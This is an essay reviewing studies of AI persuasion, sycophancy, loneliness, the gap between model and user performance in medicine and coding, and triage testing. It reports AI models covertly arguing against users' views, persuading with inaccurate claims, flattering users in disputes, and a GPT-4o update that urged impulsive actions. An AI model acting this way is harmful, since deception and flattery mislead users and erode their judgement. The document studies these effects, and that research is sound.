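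When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the coached debaters' speed and reply length, its advantage in persuasiveness disappeared. Without the limits, it wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

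*Just the Facts* found that a concise AI that made about a third fewer claims was not detectably less persuasive, but its estimates were too imprecise to contradict this. Persuasiveness rose with the logarithm of the number of claims, so making a third fewer should reduce it by about 1.5 points, which is too small a loss for the study to detect.

A developer could now learn something about a new model's persuasiveness by counting its claims, without recruiting anyone. This is possible only because thousands of conversations with people established the link between the number of claims and persuasiveness, and it works only for the immediate effect. The count also doesn't measure whether the claims are true. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants who heard more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their conversation partner had made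 things up.

Whether a 13-point shift is a harm or a benefit therefore depends on how it was produced. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. Sound arguments and invented statistics can shift someone's view of a tax by the same number of points, but only the invented statistics mislead them. The models varied widely in accuracy, so the same measured shift could be mostly good for one model's audience and mostly bad for another's.

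### From opinions to donations

A changed opinion may not lead to action. In earlier work by much the same team, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), AI got people to act, for example by signing petitions, but its effects on attitudes and behaviour could be uncorrelated. Supplying lots of information, which works best for changing opinions, was less effective at getting people to act.

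Hackenburg and colleagues ran a separate experiment with real money. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and gave each participant a £1 bonus to keep or donate to the charity. Compared with the control group, people who talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more, and people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. The charity benefits, and a donor who heard true information about its work was not obviously harmed. However, people had little reason to resist because only £1 was at stake.

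The effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, a median of ten months after the political conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants in the donation experiment got another £1 after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. An effect of almost two points after ten months is large for a 14-minute chat, but much less alarming than the initial 13.

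### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, researchers paid people to sit through an argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried something closer to ordinary use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- a chatbot that covertly argued against the participant's existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up
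- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no policy question, these effects are equivalent to shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

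The contrast is easiest to understand by noting that a one-session test measures how far people move once they are in the conversation, but not how many people would have it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes this point with an older distinction from political science, that people must receive a message before they can accept it. If a million voters all had the open conversation, 210,000 would change their answer. If only 2% had it, 4,200 would. If about 15% of that change lasted ten months, as in the British follow-up, about 630 voters would still hold their changed answer.

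By the same arithmetic, the covert chatbot looks more harmful than its 1-point effect suggests. If all million voters used it, 10,000 would change their answer, more than twice as many as open conversations would change by reaching 2% of voters. Open persuasion would have to reach about 5% of voters to match it. Very few organisations could do this, because it requires control of a chatbot that most people already use. They are the companies that make the chatbots and any government able to pressure them.

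The 1-point effect may not be real. If the three groups were equal in size, a simple comparison between two of them would have a standard error of about 0.044 standard deviations, which is larger than the effect. Adjusting for people's earlier opinions would make the estimate more precise, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero, or two or three times the estimate. The trial also covered only one policy. The average effect depends on both how often the subject came up and how persuasive each covert argument was, and the chatbot has few chances to persuade a user who rarely talks about economics.

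Covert argument may be weak because it limits how many claims a chatbot can make, if the number of claims is mostly what persuades people. A chatbot hiding its purpose can't list 37 facts about a tax to someone who wanted help with a household budget. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports results consistent with this. Models told to argue a side had a large effect on people's opinions, while models left to their natural political leaning had no detectable effect. An evaluator could measure that leaning precisely by testing the model alone, and might reasonably worry about it, but in this experiment it did not detectably change the opinions of the people who talked to the model.

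In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside studies, its effects should be visible by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can get the technology. The lack of visible effects is decent evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against small ones, because a one-point shift would be hard to distinguish from everything else that moves opinion in an election year. The reach of AI persuasion could also grow, since campaigns already send billions of text messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some have begun using AI to continue the conversation when a voter replies.

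Covert persuasion is still wrong, because the users never agreed to it. A red team could have got a chatbot to argue secretly against its users' views, but it could not have known that two months of this would change so few minds.

### Flattery and apologies

People often ask chatbots about quarrels with friends, partners and relatives, and chatbots tend to take their side. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for excessive agreement or flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied it first in models alone and then with people.

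In the model test, 11 models responded to 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case. On average, 51% of the models' responses contradicted that verdict. Across all the study's data, the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did.

A test like this can't show whether users notice the flattery and discount it. Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments to find out how it affects people, with 1,604 participants in total. In one, 804 people read about an imaginary dispute and then either a flattering reply or a critical one. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an AI built to be sycophantic or not. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair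 the relationship, for example by apologising.

| Effect of the sycophantic AI, compared with the other AI | Imaginary dispute | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Both effects were smaller when the conflict was real. The effect on willingness to repair was only a third as large, so studies of imaginary conflicts may exaggerate it. Participants also rated the flattering AI's answers about 9% better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Companies that train models on users' ratings will therefore tend to make them more flattering. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering.

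Less willingness to apologise is probably a harm when the person was at fault, and it falls partly on someone who never used the chatbot. For someone who had done nothing wrong, feeling more in the right could be an improvement. Cheng and colleagues had the forum's verdict on the imaginary disputes, but they had none on the real ones because they heard only one side. They deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably right.

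The control group talked to an AI that did not flatter, so the experiments show how sycophancy changes the effects of AI advice. They don't show whether a sycophantic AI is worse than a loyal friend, who may also take your side. They also measured intentions straight after the conversation, so a half-point drop on a seven-point scale might mean that someone never apologizes, or it might disappear by the next morning.

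### Loneliness and dependence

Emotional reliance develops slowly, so a single session is nearly useless for studying it. In the largest early trial, described in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people over four weeks and more than 300,000 messages. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), reports that the team registered its hypotheses in advance, paid participants $100 and used established questionnaires for all four outcomes.

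OpenAI's original summary reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and that non-personal conversations tended to increase dependence, especially among heavy users. The revised paper reports no significant effects from any of the assigned conditions. It still reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more did consistently worse, whichever condition they were in.

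That finding is easy to misread because the researchers did not assign how much people used the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, but lonely people may also use a chatbot more, and an event such as a divorce could lead to both. OpenAI says the correlations do not establish causes. It adds that people who attach easily to others, or who saw the AI as a friend, were more likely to do badly.

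The null result also doesn't show that chatbots have no effect. The trial compared kinds of chatbot use and had no group without a chatbot. With about 327 people per mode, a simple comparison could reliably detect only differences of about a fifth of a standard deviation or more, and a smaller effect could matter a great deal across hundreds of millions of users.

A newer test examines models alone for behaviour that might cause attachment. In *Eudaimonia*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sent 26 models 969 opening messages taken or adapted from real ChatGPT conversations. They counted how often each model broke rules against behaviour such as unprompted flattery, claiming to have feelings, or offering itself in place of human company. Grok 3 broke a rule in 67.3% of the cases where a message tested one, and Grok 4.7, released 19 months later, did so in 13.8%. Huang and colleagues picked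 messages likely to provoke these lapses, so the rates are higher than in everyday use. Grok's conduct improved, but a benchmark can't show whether anyone became less attached as a result.

Two later trials varied whether people used AI at all. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) describes one by Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and others at the University of British Columbia. They assigned nearly 300 first-term students to spend two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting daily with an AI companion designed to be as supportive as possible, or writing one sentence a day in a private journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely. The companion did no better than the journal, and on this measure it neither helped nor harmed. It would probably have scored highly on a test of the model alone, because its designers had aimed for warmth and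 attentiveness.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days or, in the control group, for one day. At the end, the 14-day group was less lonely than the control group (p = 0.03), saw more people in person and spent more time socialising. Two weeks after going back to AI, the 14-day group was still less lonely than the control group (p = 0.02).

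This is the best evidence so far that ordinary use of AI affects loneliness, because the people who gave it up were chosen at random, but it is not strong. Neither result on loneliness would pass the 0.5% threshold that *Principles and Guidelines* recommends for new claims about AI. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have made an effort to see friends because they expected to have a better fortnight. Oddly, the gap did not close once people went back to their assistants. They may have kept up the contacts they had made, or the estimates may be noisy.

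About 84% of participants said they mainly used AI for productivity, and participants explained that without it they asked other people for help with things they would otherwise have given to the assistant. If this is how the effect arises, a benchmark like Huang and colleagues' would miss it. A model could avoid flattery, never claim to have feelings, and still leave its user a little lonelier by fixing a spreadsheet that a colleague would have helped with. Whether that is a harm overall depends on how useful the AI's help was, and a user thinking of cutting down would also want to know how much slower people worked without it.

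## Why users get less from a model than it can do

People in the persuasion experiments only had to read what the AI wrote. Someone who uses a chatbot to get something done also has to describe the problem, judge the reply and act on it. If any of these steps goes wrong, a person with a very capable model may do no better than a person without one.

Potential capability is the best performance a model reaches when skilled prompters test it directly. Realized capability is the performance real users reach with its help. Most benchmarks estimate potential capability, but a health service considering a chatbot for patients mainly needs to know about realized capability. Potential capability matters more to anyone worried about misuse, since a determined attacker may practise until they nearly reach it.

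When a question has a right answer, users get it from a model only if they convey the relevant facts, the model answers well, and they recognise the good answer and adopt it. Suppose users convey enough 80% of the time, the model then answers well 90% of the time, and users adopt 70% of its good answers. Only about half of users (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.504) will get the right answer from the model, although it would score 90% on a benchmark.

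### The Oxford trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) measured most of this chain in a randomized trial. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday medical problems and revised them until they agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that a patient in each scenario should consider.

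Between August and October 2024, 1,298 adults living in the UK imagined themselves in one or two of the scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned them to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Everyone then chose a level of care and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers also pasted the scenarios into the three models and asked them the same questions.

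| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Conversation with a participant mentioned one | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Participant's final answer named one | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 47% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
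| Participant chose it | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | 44.2% or less | about 43% |

The control group's 47% comes from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*, a German news report on the trial. People without a chatbot were clearly better at naming a relevant condition but no better or worse at choosing the level of care, which matters more for a patient's safety. All four groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was.

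With GPT-4o, the right condition was lost during the conversation in 29 of every 100 cases, and between the conversation and the final answer in at least 31 more. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants named an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They were therefore only slightly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

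Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list. This favored longer lists, and chatbots tend to answer at length, while the participants mostly named one condition. The scoring can't explain why the control group did better than people with chatbots, though, because the same rule applied to both groups.

Participants did not seem to notice that the chatbots had failed to help. Those who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical questions.

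### Thirty conversations

To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the participant mentioned more symptoms later. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, asked about severe stomach pains without saying where the pain was or how often it came, and Command R+ suggested indigestion.

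The models made mistakes too. Two of them answered correctly, then added wrong answers when the participant gave more detail. Two others focused on a single term that was not central to the scenario, in one case "Saudi Arabia". One model recommended calling part of an American phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency line.

Some participants made the model's task harder by asking narrow questions, such as whether stress could be causing the problem. One deliberately withheld information to check whether the model's suggestions fitted it. Two seem to have judged the model as they would a person, and one of them explained that the AI had "seemed pretty confident". A few participants did well, redirecting the model after it misread their symptoms.

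In one pair of conversations, two participants described the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, to GPT-4o. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to go to the emergency room and the other to rest in a dark room.

Bean and colleagues treat this as the model giving inconsistent answers to similar messages. In *Medical chatbots*, Lumley (2026), a biostatistician, puts more weight on the missing fact, noting that doctors, like plumbers and lawyers, have to learn what to ask people who don't know which details matter. Both points hold here. The participant left out an important symptom, but GPT-4o also didn't act on the stiff neck, another warning sign, or ask how the headache had started.

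### Exam questions and simulated patients

Bean and colleagues tried two ways of predicting these failures without recruiting participants. First, they tested the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams, that mentioned the conditions in the study's scenarios. The models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with them. In several cases, models scored above 80% on the benchmark questions while participants using them scored below 20%.

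The lack of a relationship is weaker evidence than it seems, because some scenarios had very few matching questions. Tinnitus had six and the bleed around the brain had ten, so chance alone could hide a modest relationship. But chance could not repeatedly produce a passing grade from a success rate of 20%.

Second, they replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and had it consult each of the three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, compared with about a third for real people. They also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

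If simulated patients were a good guide to real people, real people would do about ten points better in scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better, a slope of 1. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the level of care, and between −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions. Each slope is imprecise because it is based on only ten scenarios, but the upper end of every interval was below 0.65. One possible reason for the low slopes is that a language model is much better than most people at summarising a page of symptoms and following the advice it gets.

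### Old models, invented symptoms and expert prompts

Critics have raised three main objections to the trial. The first is that its models are out of date. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had phased out the version of GPT-4o that participants used. An OpenAI spokesperson said the models now behind ChatGPT are much better at health questions and ask a follow-up question about six times as often, according to *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

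More follow-up questions should help with the first link. Better medical knowledge might help less, because the models in the trial already named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario. They had more room to improve at judging urgency. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* tested 16 ChatGPT models on 45 written cases, and newer models were not better overall. The best, o1-mini, chose the right level of care 78% of the time. The test involved no users, and its newest models were ones such as o4-mini, so it doesn't show how the models of late 2026 perform.

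The second objection is that participants were pretending. Ethan Goh, who leads a research network on medical AI at Stanford University, told the New York Times that people may talk differently about their own health. Someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and can answer any question about it, while a participant has only the written description. A real patient might also be frightened and describe things badly. The control group had the same invented symptoms, but this does not fully answer the objection, because a chatbot depends more than a search engine on how well the user describes the problem.

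Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the queries in the solo test had probably come from people experienced with language models, which made it somewhat misleading to say that the models did better alone. The models did have unusually good input, since doctors had written the scenarios. Potential capability is by definition the result under such favourable conditions, and nobody should expect patients to reach 95%. But her objection does not affect the comparison between participants with chatbots and the control group, which is the better guide for a health service.

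### Doctors

In several trials, doctors did not get much more out of the same models than patients do, which suggests that the main trouble isn't patients not knowing which symptoms matter. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with either their usual resources or those resources plus GPT-4. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

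The adjusted difference between the two groups of doctors was 2 points, with an interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The doctors with GPT-4 were not detectably faster either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that they averaged 519 seconds per case, against 565 for the others.

Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors wrote poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted them, but the trial did not test these explanations. Bean and colleagues cite a similar result for radiologists reading chest X-rays, who did no better with AI than without it and worse than the AI alone.

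Other trials found benefits. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 points (uncertainty interval 2.7 to 10.2) but added about two minutes per case. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the rates were 85.3% and 0%.

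The students may have gained so much because they had few ideas of their own to weigh against the model's answer. A student who has never seen a disease has no initial diagnosis to defend, while a doctor who scores 74% unaided has good reason to trust her own judgement most of the time. If this explanation is right, the gap between what the model can do and what users get from it is smallest when users know enough to describe the case properly but not enough to dispute the answer. Nobody has tested this directly, and the trials differ in too many other ways to settle it.

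Users would narrow the gap if they followed the model more often, but its mistakes would then be more dangerous. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested this with 46 doctors who assess skin conditions. Each answered 16 questions with help from a model whose answers or citations were wrong on some of them, and the invitation did not mention the errors. The model made the doctors more accurate overall, but it also led them to rely on it when it was wrong.

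Suppose, with invented figures, that a doctor is right in 70 cases out of 100 and a model in 86, and that the doctor is right in 8 of the 14 cases the model gets wrong. If she always follows the model, she corrects 24 errors and makes 8 new ones. Her total rises from 70 to 86, which hides the 8 patients who are worse off than if she had not used the model. If she always knew when to disagree with it, she would get 94 cases right.

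Ordinary users seem to find it harder than doctors do to judge the quality of chatbots' medical answers. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had doctors and ten lay people rate answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions written as a patient might ask them. The doctors saw clear differences in quality between the chatbots, while the lay raters liked all three about equally. The lay sample was small and mostly young women in Europe, but the result fits the trouble the Oxford participants had in choosing among the models' suggestions.

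Records of routine care give a more favourable picture, though they are harder to interpret. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* covers 102,059 online consultations in which doctors could see an AI's list of possible diagnoses, and they chose one from the list 84.2% of the time. The doctors and the AI usually agreed, but this doesn't show whether they were right or whether the doctors would have reached the same diagnosis without the list.

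### Software developers

Programmers can usually tell whether an answer works by running it, so judging a model's answers should be much easier in programming than in medicine. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested how much AI helped 16 experienced developers, who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The team randomly allowed or barred AI on each of the developers' 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. When allowed AI, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

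The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Beforehand they had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. Experts also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with economists forecasting a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest where the time went. The developers knew much about their projects that nobody had written down, and they reported that the AI did not use this knowledge. Although they were experts, they failed to convey these facts to the AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output, and 4% waiting for it.

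Unlike the Oxford participants, these users could recognise a bad answer, but doing so took time. Scientists also spend time checking AI output. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports on a survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. Among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

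Another part of the gap came from different definitions of success. Becker and colleagues found early evidence that AI agents, which work through a task by themselves, could often write the core code for similar tasks. But the agents usually left out documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules. A benchmark that only runs the code would pass such work, while the maintainers of a project with more than a million lines of code would send it back.

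Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from the slowdown, because the developers knew their code unusually well and worked on unusually large, old projects. Beginners, or experts starting a new project, might well have been faster with AI.

Unlike METR's first study, its second suggested that AI saved developers time. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, though many developers held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. The estimated saving was 18% for returning developers and much smaller for new recruits. Only ten developers were returning, and the interval for their estimate ran from a 38% saving to a 9% slowdown.

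METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was busy, had trouble saying how long a task had taken. The evidence that AI now saves experienced developers time is decent, but METR considers the new data very weak evidence of how much time it saves.

Asking people directly produces much bigger numbers. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher may build an interactive chart in an hour that would otherwise have taken a week, but the chart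 may not matter much to the project.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

### What could narrow the gap

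There is little evidence so far that practice helps, though it is the most obvious remedy. Becker and colleagues found no clear improvement during developers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, and those who had used it before the trial slowed down about as much as the rest. In METR's survey, people with more experience of AI tools did report larger gains, but users can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up, so the reported gains could reflect optimism as much as skill.

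There is better evidence for having the model ask questions. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif et al., 2026), a Google study, randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to discuss their real symptoms with one of five chatbots. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four asked for more information first, using either the standard questions doctors learn to ask or questions the model chose itself. These four were 27.57% more accurate on average. Letting the model choose its own questions worked about as well as giving it the doctors' list.

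This also answers part of the objection about invented symptoms, because accuracy fell when real patients led the conversation too. But only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis from a doctor, and the researchers had to rely on those reports to judge who was right. More importantly, they scored the chatbot's list of five possible diagnoses, not what users believed afterwards or whether they went to the right place for care, so the study covers the first two links but not the third.

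The Oxford figures suggest how much the third link matters. At most 34.5% of GPT-4o's users named a relevant condition, and 65.7% of conversations mentioned one, so participants adopted no more than about 53% of the correct suggestions. If better questions had raised the share of conversations mentioning a relevant condition to the 94.7% that GPT-4o achieved alone, and participants had still adopted 53% of the correct suggestions, about 50% of them would have named a relevant condition, only slightly more than the 47% in the control group. If they had instead adopted every correct suggestion in their actual conversations, the figure would have been 65.7%.

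This calculation is rough because some participants must have known the answer already, so the true rate of adoption was probably lower. But a model that has asked the right questions can give one firm answer instead of several vague ones, which might make people more likely to accept it. Designers could test this by varying how the chatbot presents its conclusion, for example by having it put the most dangerous possibility first. They would also need to include cases where the chatbot is wrong, or they would reward whichever design is best at getting people to agree.

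Agents also reduce how much depends on the user. An agent that can read a whole code repository doesn't need the user to paste in the relevant file, and it can run its own tests before it hands over the result. Epoch AI, a research group, studied 7,524 changes to OpenAI's public Codex repository between April 2025 and June 2026. It found that on a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that AI models estimated would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. People working on an AI coding tool are probably unusually good at using one, so the figures describe what skilled users can achieve rather than what most do.

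Agents help least when the facts they need are not in any file. An agent cannot look up how suddenly a headache began or which shortcut a project's maintainers have agreed to avoid, so it has to ask the user, and the user has to answer well.

### Whether newer models have narrowed it

The best reason to think that users are getting more from AI than they did comes from software development. METR's estimate for returning developers changed from a slowdown to a time saving within about a year, and in its later pilot, people worked faster with Fable 5 than with the older Opus 4.6. But users can gain even as the gap between their results and the model's own widens. If a model's score alone rises from 60 to 90 while its users' score rises from 40 to 55, the gap grows from 20 points to 35. Neither METR study compared people using a model with the same model working alone, so they can't show whether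 the gap has grown or shrunk.

In medicine, nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models. OpenAI's figure on follow-up questions and the *SymptomAI* results suggest that the first link is stronger now, but neither shows whether people recognise a good answer any better than they did in 2024. A repeat would not need an enormous budget, since Bean and colleagues paid their participants £2.25 each, about £2,900 in all, and have published their scenarios and data.

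## When tests with people and tests of the model disagree

In the Oxford medical trial, the models did well when tested alone but badly when people used them, and the result with people was the better guide for a health service. Tests with people aren't always the better guide, because people sometimes like a system that is bad for them. Tests of a model can mislead too, because some are so artificial that a failure may be due as much to the test as to the model. Before choosing between two conflicting results, evaluators have to find out why they differ.

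### The update that users liked

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew about the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

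OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested a new version of its model before launch. Offline tests, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users and severe harms. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. The users who got the new version seemed to like it. Expert testers also chatted with the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the new version because users approved, and later called this the wrong decision.

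The test with people failed too. It measured whether users liked the answers, and Cheng and colleagues found that users tend to like flattery. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals used to train the model, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The A/B test judged the model partly by the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to reveal that training on ratings had gone wrong.

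Testing the model alone for sycophancy could have caught the problem. OpenAI had no such test before launch, though its researchers were already studying related issues such as emotional reliance. It has since added one and promised to let doubts about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was giving automated tests and A/B results more weight than the testers' concerns. In hindsight he is right, but OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they often had, their unease was a weak warning. Even then, it was a good reason to spend a few days finding out what felt off, which would have been much less disruptive than a rollback.

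### ChatGPT Health and the exam format

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, a team led from Mount Sinai in New York, began testing how well it judged urgency (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 60 short cases and sent each one in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether friends or family had played down the symptoms, and whether something such as insurance made it hard to get care. The chatbot had to rate each case from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

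In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (51.6%), OpenAI's product chose C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. This is under-triage, or recommending less urgent care than a patient needs. Healthcare Brew (2026) noted OpenAI's position that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". Ramaswamy and colleagues respond that millions of people will use it to judge urgency anyway.

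The 64 answers covered only two illnesses. ChatGPT Health under-triaged an asthma attack in 28 of 32 answers, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. In an extra test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, it recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. Including those answers would lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 17% (33 of 192). Neither figure is an estimate of how often the product fails in real emergencies, because that depends on which emergencies people ask it about.

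The prompt also resembled an exam, with instructions to use only the information in the message, explain the answer in at most 150 words, and pick a letter even if the chatbot would normally ask questions first. In the published peer review file, reviewers objected that real patients do not write like this. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tried no other wording and had no data on real use. They argued that complete, well-organised information probably made the test easier than real life.

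Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. In the first version, released in March, they attributed the failures to the format rather than the models. Five models judged 17 newly written cases correctly 63.6% of the time under exam rules and 70.1% of the time when they got patient-style messages and could answer freely. On the asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in 0, 4 and 6 of 25 attempts when they had to answer with a letter, but in all 25 when they could write prose.

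The team then ran the original 60 cases through six models, changing one feature at a time, and the advantage of free answers disappeared:

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 cases | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the full exam rules | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
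| Patient-style | One letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The under-triage rate in the last column ranges from 17% to 50% for the same four emergency cases. Much of the difference comes from converting the models' prose answers into a letter. When a patient-style message described ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically said to check glucose and ketones now, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or the person could not check them. Two AI judges had to score the main recommendation in these answers, and they often chose C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D every time.

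Whether the prose is worse advice than the letter depends on the reader. A person without a glucose meter who follows it to the end will go to hospital, but one who stops at "get seen today" may ring a clinic and wait. Neither study involved patients, so neither can show how many people would do each. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region. They now say their results do not support the general claim that natural conversation fixes triage.

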